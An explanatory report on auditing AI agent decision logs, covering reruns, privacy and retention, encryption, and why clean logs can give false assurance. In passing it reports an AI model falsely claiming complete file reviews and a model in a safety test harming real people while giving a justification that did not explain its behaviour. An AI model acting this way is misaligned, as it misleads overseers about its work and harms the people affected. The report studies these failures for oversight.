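Removing the earlier refunds cuts the refusal rate by 50 percentage points, from 90% to 40%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. A better photograph cuts it by 10 points, with a margin of about 14, so the true effect could be zero. The photograph was the logged reason for the refusal, and that reason now looks unfaithful to how the decision was made.

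The auditor needs many runs because a model picks its words partly at random. Without the earlier refunds, the model would still refuse 40% of the time, so an auditor who reran it only once might wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. If the auditor instead changed something irrelevant, such as the order number, the model would approve the refund 10% of the time, and a single rerun might make the order number look decisive. Smyth and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they gave Claude Opus 5 five tasks and ran each one 20 times. In 39 of the 100 runs it touched every file, in 25 it admitted a gap and in 36 it falsely claimed a complete review. The outcome must have varied between runs of the same task, because otherwise each of those totals would be a multiple of 20.

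Reducing the model's randomness makes the results more consistent, but it tests a setting that the live workflow did not use. Even thousands of runs show only how the model tends to decide. The unchanged request was approved in 5 of the 50 runs, so the customer was partly unlucky, and no rerun can show why the original run ended in refusal.

Changing one input at a time can also hide a cause. If a poor photograph and a history of refunds were each enough for a refusal, the model would still refuse after the auditor changed only one of them, and neither would seem to have caused the refusal. The auditor has to try changing both together.

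Model changes limit reruns even more. Once the provider withdraws the version that refused the blender refund, a rerun can only show how its successor behaves. The retailer can't wait for a customer to complain, because the model may be gone if the complaint arrives a year later. It could instead rerun a small sample of refusals every week and keep the results with the log. The results wouldn't explain one customer's refusal, but they would show whether earlier refunds were affecting decisions at the time.

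*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used reruns to examine a security incident in one of UK AISI's own tests, in which a model took harmful action against real people outside the test. In these simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently took the harmful action in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said the action would harm real people. Its stated belief that the people were simulated therefore can't explain all of its behaviour. An investigator with only the original log could have taken the justification for an honest mistake.

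### Reasons that approvers pick from a menu

A human approver's recorded reason should be tested in the same way. Suppose approver 3 approves the $240 refund for the coffee machine, then picks "damage confirmed" from a menu of reasons that also lists wrong item, late delivery, goodwill and other. The approver gives this reason after making the decision, and the menu limits it to what its designer thought of. If "other" requires typing, an approver with 200 cases a day has an incentive to avoid it. The approval field in Bindschaedler and colleagues' format has no place for a reason.

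An auditor can disprove some of these reasons if the log records what the approver opened. Suppose the five approvers choose "damage confirmed" 600 times in a day but open the photograph in only 420 of those cases. Unless they could see the damage some other way, at least 180 of the recorded reasons are false. Smyth and colleagues use the same check on agents that claim to have read files they never opened.

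For the other 420, someone would have to vary the evidence. Showing approver 3 the coffee machine again won't work, because people remember earlier requests. The retailer could instead add invented requests to the queue in pairs that differ only in whether the photograph shows damage, and randomly assign the two requests in each pair to different approvers. If approvers approve both versions equally often and choose "damage confirmed" for both, the damage isn't determining their decisions.

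The retailer can also ask approver 3, who might give a reason that the menu lacked, such as a supervisor's request to clear the queue. It would have to ask soon, because after a month of 20 working days the approver will have handled about 4,000 more requests and will probably reconstruct the answer from the same record that the auditor is trying to check.

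## The costs of recording too much

An auditor rerunning the refused request for a $90 blender refund needs the whole prompt, including the customer's message, her photograph and her earlier refunds. The retailer could make this possible by storing everything about every request forever. Whether that would be too much depends on what the log is for.

Over-collection means recording more than the log's purpose needs, in a way that harms privacy, security or review. The organisation has to write that purpose down before anyone can apply the definition. Suppose the retailer decides that its log exists to show that each refund followed the policy and who authorised it. Someone can then test each field by asking what an auditor could check only with that field. The approval time easily passes this test, but the customer's home address probably doesn't, because the money goes to her card.

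Other fields are harder to judge. A refund policy might allow refunds within 30 days, or later if the customer was ill, and a customer might write on day 45 to explain that she was in hospital, with details of her operation. The auditor needs to know that the exception applied, so the log needs a label such as "late, illness exception", but not the medical details. With only the label, though, the auditor has to trust the model that chose it. The retailer could keep her message for 90 days, while someone might still dispute the decision, and then keep only the label, because storing the message would no longer be justified.

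A purpose as vague as "improving our service" would justify recording almost any field. A log can also contain too much and too little at once, for example every word of a customer's message but not the time of approval.

### The case for logging everything

The usual argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which field will matter, and nobody can recover data that was never saved. Ojewale and colleagues give this some support, observing that when an AI system causes harm, the records investigators need are often scattered across tools or were never captured.

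Their two invented cases give mixed support to the claim about unpredictable fields. In one, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the customer complains months later. The bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt template and settings it used, and who approved any emergency fix. Nearly all of this is system metadata that the bank could have listed before launch. In the other, a hospital finds that patients with abnormal test results were followed up late. The reviewers want to know how often doctors accepted the assistant's draft notes with few edits. A hospital that had recorded only "note accepted" couldn't work that out, and it might well not have anticipated the question.

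If the log omits the model's own text, that text may be lost for good, because a rerun may not reproduce it. But the log doesn't need a full copy of an order record or a photograph that another of the retailer's systems already keeps. It needs only a reference to the file and a fingerprint to show that the file hasn't changed.

The argument also assumes that people will be able to use what they saved. The newspapers and other publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) quote a letter in which the company says it has no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. An investigator with billions of these records may still not know what some of the fields mean.

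### Personal data and the right to erasure

Two principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, apply directly to logs. Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. Storage limitation requires a company to stop keeping data in a form that identifies people once the purpose no longer requires it. A retailer with customers in the EU that stores the hospital story for ten years may therefore be breaking the law, even if nobody ever reads it. Because data must also be "adequate", a log with too little detail to account for a refusal could fail the data minimisation principle too.

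Data protection law can still apply to a log that leaves out the content of messages. An account number or an internet address is personal data if someone can link it to a person. Replacing a name with a customer number makes little difference while the retailer still holds the list that matches numbers to names.

Customers can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for legal claims. The retailer could refuse to erase a payment record that tax rules require, but it would struggle to justify keeping the details of the operation on that ground.

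Erasing log entries conflicts with keeping the log tamper-evident. Sharif's tombstones avoid this conflict within a hash chain. But nobody can remove an entry from a public blockchain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only fingerprints there.

Even a fingerprint can reveal the content it was made from. If it covers only a refund amount, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 100,000 amounts from $0.01 to $1,000.00 in about a second and see which one matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it and keeping that value secret.

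### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text, secret access keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Visitors could also run commands on the database, so they could have altered the logs. DeepSeek blocked public access after Wiz reported the problem. It is unclear whether anyone else had accessed the database before then.

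Recording less would not have prevented DeepSeek's exposure, which was caused by a missing password, but it would have made the exposure less serious. If the logs had held only metadata, a stranger would have learned only when people used the service and which internal programs handled their requests. But the software also logged chats and access keys. Access keys are especially risky to log because they can open other systems, and an auditor hardly ever needs the key itself to establish who used it.

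How long a company keeps content also affects how much a breach could expose. A retailer that handles 10,000 requests a day and stores customers' messages for 180 days holds 1.8 million of them at any time. Deleting them after 30 days would reduce that to 300,000.

### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Courts can also order a company to hand over its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI products, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs because users' conversations could show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work.

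OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025, it told the court hearing news publishers' lawsuit against it that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers now say this was false. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, so people who deleted a chat that summer could not be sure it was gone.

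According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the replies.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, with one exception. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI must keep future logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers listed. It must also hold the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

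By then the two sides were also disputing how much OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and agreed to start with 20 million, stripped of identifying details. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI then offered to search that sample and produce only conversations involving the publishers' works. Wang ordered the full sample in November 2025, reasoning that a complete analysis also needed conversations that seemed irrelevant.

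Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes OpenAI's objection that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order to hand over 20 million chat logs in January 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument from users' privacy. He compared the case with one about wiretaps and found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. By that reasoning, a company that routinely keeps data weakens its own case for protecting it. Bloomberg Law suggests that the privacy problem might not have arisen if OpenAI had collected less data and kept it for less time.

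In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). These date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, kept deleting them after the May 2025 order, and hid its ability to search its logs. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on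 sanctions, though OpenAI might not list a ruling against it. The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, was still before Stein on 11 November. That day, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

The case shows that both keeping and deleting logs carry legal risk. Logs that a company didn't need can become evidence for its opponents, but once it can foresee a lawsuit, deleting relevant logs can bring penalties. A retailer therefore has to set its deletion schedule before then. Suppose a batch of kettles injures people. The retailer can defend the absence of older messages if it has always deleted customers' messages after 90 days, but probably not if it shortened the period to 90 days on the day the first lawyer wrote. It also needs a way to suspend deletion only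 for messages about that kettle, or it may have to suspend deletion for everything.

Recording too much also costs money. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its court fights with AI companies. Stored conversations can prompt separate lawsuits. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

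### What people write when others will read it

A detailed log may also change what staff put in it. Some indirect evidence comes from medicine. Delbanco and colleagues (2012) ran a trial at three American sites in which 105 primary-care doctors let their patients read the notes from their visits online. Between 3% and 36% of the doctors, depending on the site, said afterwards that they had changed what they wrote.

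These are doctors' own reports, and the trial changed who could read the notes, not how much the system recorded. Some of the changes may have been improvements, such as plainer language. The range is too wide to predict what would happen in a refund department, but the results do suggest that some people may write records differently when more people can read them.

Approver 3 at the retailer might type "supervisor wants the queue cleared" in a note that only the team reads, but "goodwill" in one that goes to head office and might end up in court. The second note is less useful to an auditor, even though the log is more thorough. Some approvers may stop writing such reasons down and settle the matter by phone. The retailer can reduce the incentive to do this by telling approvers exactly who can read their notes and for how long, and by keeping free-text notes out of routine performance reviews.

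### Reviewing a million calls

Logs also take time to review, and when bad events are rare, most alerts can be false alarms. Suppose an automated check examines one million tool calls, of which 100 are bad. If it catches 90% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, as Aegis did in its test, reviewers would have to sort through about 12,000 false alarms to find 90 bad calls.

| | Bad calls | Harmless calls | Total |
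|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 11,999 | 12,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 987,901 | 987,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 12,089 flags, 90 (0.74%) are real, so a reviewer would open about 134 flags for each bad call. Reviewing all of them at two minutes each would take roughly 400 hours. If each refund takes three tool calls, the retailer makes a million calls in about 33 days, so it would need two or three people reviewing flags full time.

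Catching all 100 bad calls would raise the share of flags that are real to only 0.83%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% before half the flags were real. The share also depends on how common bad calls are. If 10,000 of the million calls were bad instead of 100, about 43% of the original check's flags would be real.

The retailer can also shorten the queue by reviewing only part of what it records. Suppose 100,000 of the calls move money or send messages, and these include 90 of the 100 bad ones. If the check covers only those calls, it catches 81 bad ones and raises 1,199 false alarms. About one flag in 16 is now real, and the review takes 43 hours. The check also misses nine more bad calls than before, all among the look-ups. If the look-ups are still in the log, an investigator can go back to them after a complaint.

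Recording too much adds to review time mainly when every new kind of record also produces alerts. If a retailer starts logging its agent's full reasoning and scans it for worrying words, it will get more flags, and a tired reviewer may dismiss the real ones along with the rest.

### What storage costs

Storage is the weakest reason to record less. If the retailer's agents make a total of 80,000 model calls a day, recording 50 kB of content per call adds 4 GB a day to the log. Recording 512 bytes of metadata per call, the size of one event in the full Flight Recorder, adds 41 MB a day, about a hundredth as much.

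Over a year, that is roughly 1.5 TB of content and 15 GB of metadata. If cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the retailer would pay about $30 a month to store the content and 30 cents to store the metadata. Few companies would give up evidence to save $30 a month. Storing 10,000 photographs a day at 2 MB each would add 20 GB a day and raise the bill, but a business of this size could still afford it.

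Much of the 50 kB is also repetition, because the harness resends the instructions, the refund policy and the earlier steps of the run with every call. Storing each repeated part once would save most of the space without losing any information. The log would still contain the customer's message, which is the part that creates the privacy, security and legal problems.

### Metadata by default, content by choice

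The simplest way to reduce these problems is to record metadata about every event and add content only when someone decides to. Microsoft does this in the main audit log for Microsoft 365. Soto, in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, explains that the log deliberately leaves out the text of people's prompts and Copilot's replies, just as it leaves out the body of an email. General administrators can read the log, so if it included this text, anyone who took over an administrator's account could harvest the company's secrets. People with special privileges can find the text in a separate legal search tool.

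Anthropic has a similar arrangement for large customers of Claude. The exported audit log covers 180 days and identifies each chat by a code, but omits its title and content. Only the most senior type of account owner can export the content, through a separate procedure.

Metadata can still be revealing. Soto could tell from sign-in records alone that one user had opened Copilot from two computers, neither managed by the company. Anthropic's log can include phone numbers and internet addresses. It also records the new name when someone renames a conversation. An employee who renames a chat "Redundancies in the Leeds office" would therefore put that fact into a log designed to leave titles out.

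Without recorded content, an auditor can't rerun a decision, check whether a document contained hidden instructions, or judge whether a refusal was reasonable. Soto had to get the prompt text from the legal search tool to look for attempts to manipulate Copilot. Turning on content capture after an incident doesn't help investigate that incident.

As a compromise, the retailer could keep full content for every refund over $100 and for a random 1% of the rest (90 a day). The sample would be good enough to estimate how often the model misreads photographs, but nearly useless to a customer with a $64 kettle, whose case has a 1% chance of being in it.

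### Shorter retention and redaction

Tiered retention keeps everything for a short time and less of it later. The retailer might keep full content for 90 days and metadata alone for several years, or for whatever minimum period the law sets. If a customer complains within 90 days, the retailer preserves the content of that case. Otherwise, after 90 days, the auditor can still establish that approver 3 approved $240 at 14:05, but not what information the approver or the model was given. The retailer should base the period on how late its complaints arrive. If one in twenty arrives after 90 days, it will have to answer those complaints without the full content.

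Moving old records to cheaper storage is less drastic than deleting them, but it can have the same effect in practice. OpenAI keeps its output logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. An OpenAI employee told the court in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort that had retrieved individual conversation records from the company's main offline storage. The news organizations suing OpenAI describe the compressed logs as unsearchable. A company that relies on archived logs should test the archive every year by retrieving a few records.

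Redaction removes or masks the sensitive parts of a record and keeps the rest, but it can leave the record too incomplete to use. In the New York Times case, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions to the 20 million conversations before first producing them in December 2025. Judge Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which works out at over 1,200 redactions per conversation, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that it still masked some of their own names and web domains, the words they most needed to search for.

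Too little redaction exposes customers. In a log of this size, a tool that misses one name in a hundred would expose thousands of them. The retailer can keep the log somewhat useful by replacing each name with a consistent code, which lets an auditor see that the same customer made four requests. But a consistent code also makes it easier to work out who the customer is.

The timing of redaction also matters. If the retailer masks the text before storing it, nobody can recover the original, including an auditor who suspects that the masked words decided the case. If it stores the original and masks only the copies it hands out, a breach could still expose the original. An outsider with a masked copy also can't check it against the log, because the fingerprint in the log was computed from the unmasked text.

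### A key for each event

Encryption lets the retailer keep the full content while limiting who can read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each event in two parts. The log holds a small record with the tool's name, the time and a fingerprint of the content. A separate store holds the content, encrypted with its own key.

The recorder doesn't have to store a separate key for every event, because it can calculate them all from one master secret:

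K(t) = HKDF(master secret, t)

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), i)

HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into others and is impractical to reverse. K(t) is the key for batch t, and k(t, i) is the key for event i in that batch. The auditor investigating the coffee machine refund receives only the keys for its events. The auditor decrypts the content, hashes it, compares the result with the fingerprint in the log and checks that the record belongs to its batch. This method, called selective disclosure, keeps the other customers' messages unreadable.

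Selective disclosure relies on the retailer's cooperation. If a court demands a batch key, whoever receives it can calculate the key of every event in the batch, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. Selective disclosure also prevents an auditor from searching content across cases. An auditor with keys to three refunds can't find out whether the model refuses refunds more often when customers write poor English, because that would require reading thousands of messages.

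Encryption also lets the retailer erase content without changing the chain. If the retailer destroys the key, the encrypted text remains but nobody can read it, and the record's fingerprint still fits into the log. Destroying k(t, i) alone doesn't erase the content, since anyone with K(t) can recalculate that key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch's key material. Their formula seems to require retiring the master secret too, because anyone who has it can recalculate K(t) and recover the content. Destroying a batch key to satisfy one customer would also make up to 100 events unreadable, unless the retailer first re-encrypted the others.

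A random key for each refund would be easier to erase. At 32 bytes a key, 10,000 refunds a day would add 320 kB of keys a day. When a customer asks for her account of the operation to be removed, the retailer would delete one key and any copies in its backups. But it would have to protect a growing list of keys instead of a single secret.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the country, on how long the retailer keeps the data, and on whether someone could still link the remaining metadata to a person. Destroying the key leaves behind the record that a particular account requested a late refund on a certain date. It also leaves the fingerprint, which someone who knows everything in the message except one short detail could use to confirm a guess at that detail.

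After a key is destroyed, an auditor can verify that an event took place and that nobody has altered its record, but not what the record contained. Employees could destroy keys to hide improper refunds, just as they could misuse tombstones, so the retailer should log each key's destruction, the customer's request and who destroyed the key. The retailer can't prove to the customer that no copy of the key survives.

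## When a clean log is mistaken for proof of control

Suppose the retailer's log now contains every refund, nobody has altered it, and every refund over $100 has an approver's name and an approval time earlier than the payment. The manager looks through a month of entries and concludes that refunds are under control.

This may be false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system than its records justify. If the log would have looked the same with improper refunds in it, the manager's confidence is false assurance even if all of that month's refunds were proper.

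### From a clean log to a system under control

A log is clean if its integrity checks pass and no entry breaks a rule. The manager needs five premises to conclude from a clean log that the system is under control.

| Premise | What technology can contribute | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The log is complete | Sequence numbers, test events, comparison with other systems | Decide which events belong in the log |
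| Its entries are true | Signatures that expose later edits, a payment record to compare amounts with | Give honest approvals and reasons |
| Someone reads it | A record of who opened which entries | Read them |
| The reader could recognise a fault | Searchable fields, alerts, the evidence next to the decision | Know the policy, have enough time and pay attention |
| A recognised fault gets corrected | A ticket that stays open, a block on further payments | Have the authority to act, and use it |

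Technology supports the premises about completeness and truth fairly well, though events can still go missing. It does much less for the other three premises. For example, software can record that an auditor opened an entry, but not whether the auditor understood it.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If the manager is 90% sure of the first premise, and 90% sure of each later one given those before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

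Some controls depend on fewer assumptions. If the payment service refuses any refund larger than the price paid, that limit works even if nobody reads the log. The retailer needs someone to read the log for rules that call for judgement, such as the requirement that damage be genuine, and it gave those rules to its approvers.

### Two teams with identical logs

Suppose two teams of five approvers each receive the same 1,000 proper requests. The careful team reads every message and opens every photograph before approving each request. The careless team clicks Approve on everything, at the same times. The two logs are identical. The teams differ in what they would have done with an improper request, but none arrived.

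When some requests are improper, the two logs differ, but the difference is misleading. If 20 of the 1,000 requests are improper and the careful team rejects 18 of them, its log contains 18 rejections and probably some angry replies from customers, while the careless team's log contains only approvals. A manager who preferred the tidier log would reward the careless team.

The retailer can make careful approvers careless by giving them too many cases. Five approvers working eight-hour days without breaks have 144 seconds for each of 1,000 daily cases, which is enough to read a message and look at a photograph. If volume rises tenfold after a product recall and the retailer hires nobody, they have about 14 seconds per case. Reading a 100-word message takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary speed.

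Each entry would look the same as before, such as "approved, approver 3, 14:05". An auditor who compared consecutive timestamps would notice the rush, but the rule about prior approval applies to one refund at a time, and all 10,000 refunds would pass it. The retailer would need 50 approvers to get back to 144 seconds per refund.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Something similar seems to have happened in American health insurance. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") at the insurer Cigna. An algorithm checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. Claims that don't match go to company doctors, who sign off denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of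 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An auditor who checked only for a doctor's sign-off would have found one on every denial.

One of the signed letters went to Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna called "not medically necessary". The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

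One overturned denial doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong. Nor does a later ProPublica report, in which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, pressed Cigna about a category of denials of which about 80% were overturned. Those denials were of requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx deals with bills afterwards. Appeals wouldn't have revealed the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not be reviewed again.

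Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the list as a cheap way to refuse payments that Cigna had a right to refuse.

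Muney's defence has some force, because if the list is medically sound, reading each file would change few outcomes. But on his account, the accurate record would be "rejected based on the list". A doctor's signature under "not medically necessary" implies that a doctor assessed the individual claim, when none did.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge rejected some of their claims but let them amend the complaint, Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By 24 August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. A similar suit is under way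 in Connecticut.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

For a long time, Claude Code asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

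The 97% approval rate for commands is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were safe. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can object when a question seems worth their time. But people also reject plans because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

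Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

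Anthropic published this study to support making auto mode the default, so it should be read with some caution. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But the dangerous commands were obvious, and real faults are often subtler. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

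At 144 seconds a case, the retailer's approvers each reach their fiftieth request after two hours. Nobody has shown that attention to refunds declines as attention to coding prompts did, but if it does, approvers would work with reduced attention for three quarters of each day.

The approvers also see each request as a payment the model has proposed, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

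Training may not prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors. Both studies took place outside normal clinical work and with far more errors than a decent product would make, so they are better evidence that people follow bad advice than of how often it happens.

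The log entry "model proposed $240, approver 3 agreed" therefore doesn't record two independent opinions. The retailer could bring them closer to independent by hiding the model's proposal from the approver until the approver has decided, in a sample of cases.

### The Post Office and Horizon

British courts placed too much trust in a computer's records long before anyone used AI agents. From 1999 the Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's records, according to the Law Gazette.

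Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that senior Post Office staff knew the early version of Horizon could make errors. It also found that the organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. So the failure was partly one of correction, the last of the five premises. The rest of the report was still to come as of 8 July 2026, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, by the inquiry's chairman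 (Williams, 2026).

The law also became more favourable to computer records just as Horizon arrived. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission consulted in 1995 on dropping this rule. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office supported the change, calling the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice restated that presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), when it asked for views on reform.

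In practice the defendant has to find the evidence to the contrary, which is usually inside a system the accuser controls. It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Courts may have trusted Horizon simply because nobody gave them reason to doubt it.

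Attempts to abolish the presumption have failed so far. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that on 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed and then withdrew an amendment to end it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister seemed determined to address the matter through the rules of criminal procedure, and that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

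Ministers had argued that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof could delay prosecutions. Baroness Kidron replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence so pervasive should not be "above the law". According to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot observed that criminal courts in both countries still function, which supports Kidron's case.

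If the retailer operated in England and accused approver 3 of approving false refunds, the court would start by presuming that the log was right. Approver 3 might say that a colleague had used the account, or that the software had recorded a click that never happened. To support either claim, approver 3 would need the retailer's access records and fault reports. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system.

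### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for why organisations trust such records. He argued that the rapid spread of auditing in Britain had produced "rituals of verification". Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling the work. The organisation responds by building systems that are easy to audit. Everyone then takes comfort from a check on the paperwork, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

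Power described two ways this can go wrong. The audit can become separate from the work, as when a compliance team tidies the approval records while the approvers carry on as before. Or it can take over the work, so that approvers concentrate on filling in the fields the auditor counts. An auditor who tests whether each of the retailer's large refunds has an approval will encourage the retailer to produce approvals, which takes much less effort than judging the refunds.

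Power's argument is mostly conceptual and doesn't show that any particular audit is empty. Defenders of logging can also reply that even an unread log deters misconduct and gives investigators a record to consult later.

Olken (2007) provides good evidence that audits deter. In a study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. But villagers had been told to expect those audits, and the audits took place. An unread log deters people only while they believe that someone may read it, and staff who make obvious mistakes for a year without hearing about them will probably stop believing it. Deterrence also does little about a tired approver, who isn't weighing up whether to break a rule.

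A stronger argument for logs is that they can be useful later. Fujitsu's internal records of known errors and fault reports became important evidence in the High Court case, and without them the subpostmasters would have had much more trouble proving that Horizon was at fault. But the judgment came about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, when people had already gone to prison and some had died. A stored log is worth keeping because it can help put a failure right, but that doesn't show that the system is under control today.

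### Measuring whether review takes place

The retailer can collect evidence about the review itself, and time is the easiest measure to collect. If the software records when a case appears on screen and when the approver decides, an auditor can compare the difference with the least time the task could take. A decision after four seconds rules out a proper reading of a long message, but one after 144 seconds doesn't prove that the message was read, because the approver may have been doing something else. The auditor should look at the whole distribution, since an average of 144 seconds could come from half the cases taking 20 seconds and the other half 268. Time also becomes less informative once it is a target. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which rewards speed. If a retailer rewarded slowness instead, approvers would leave cases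 open without reading them.

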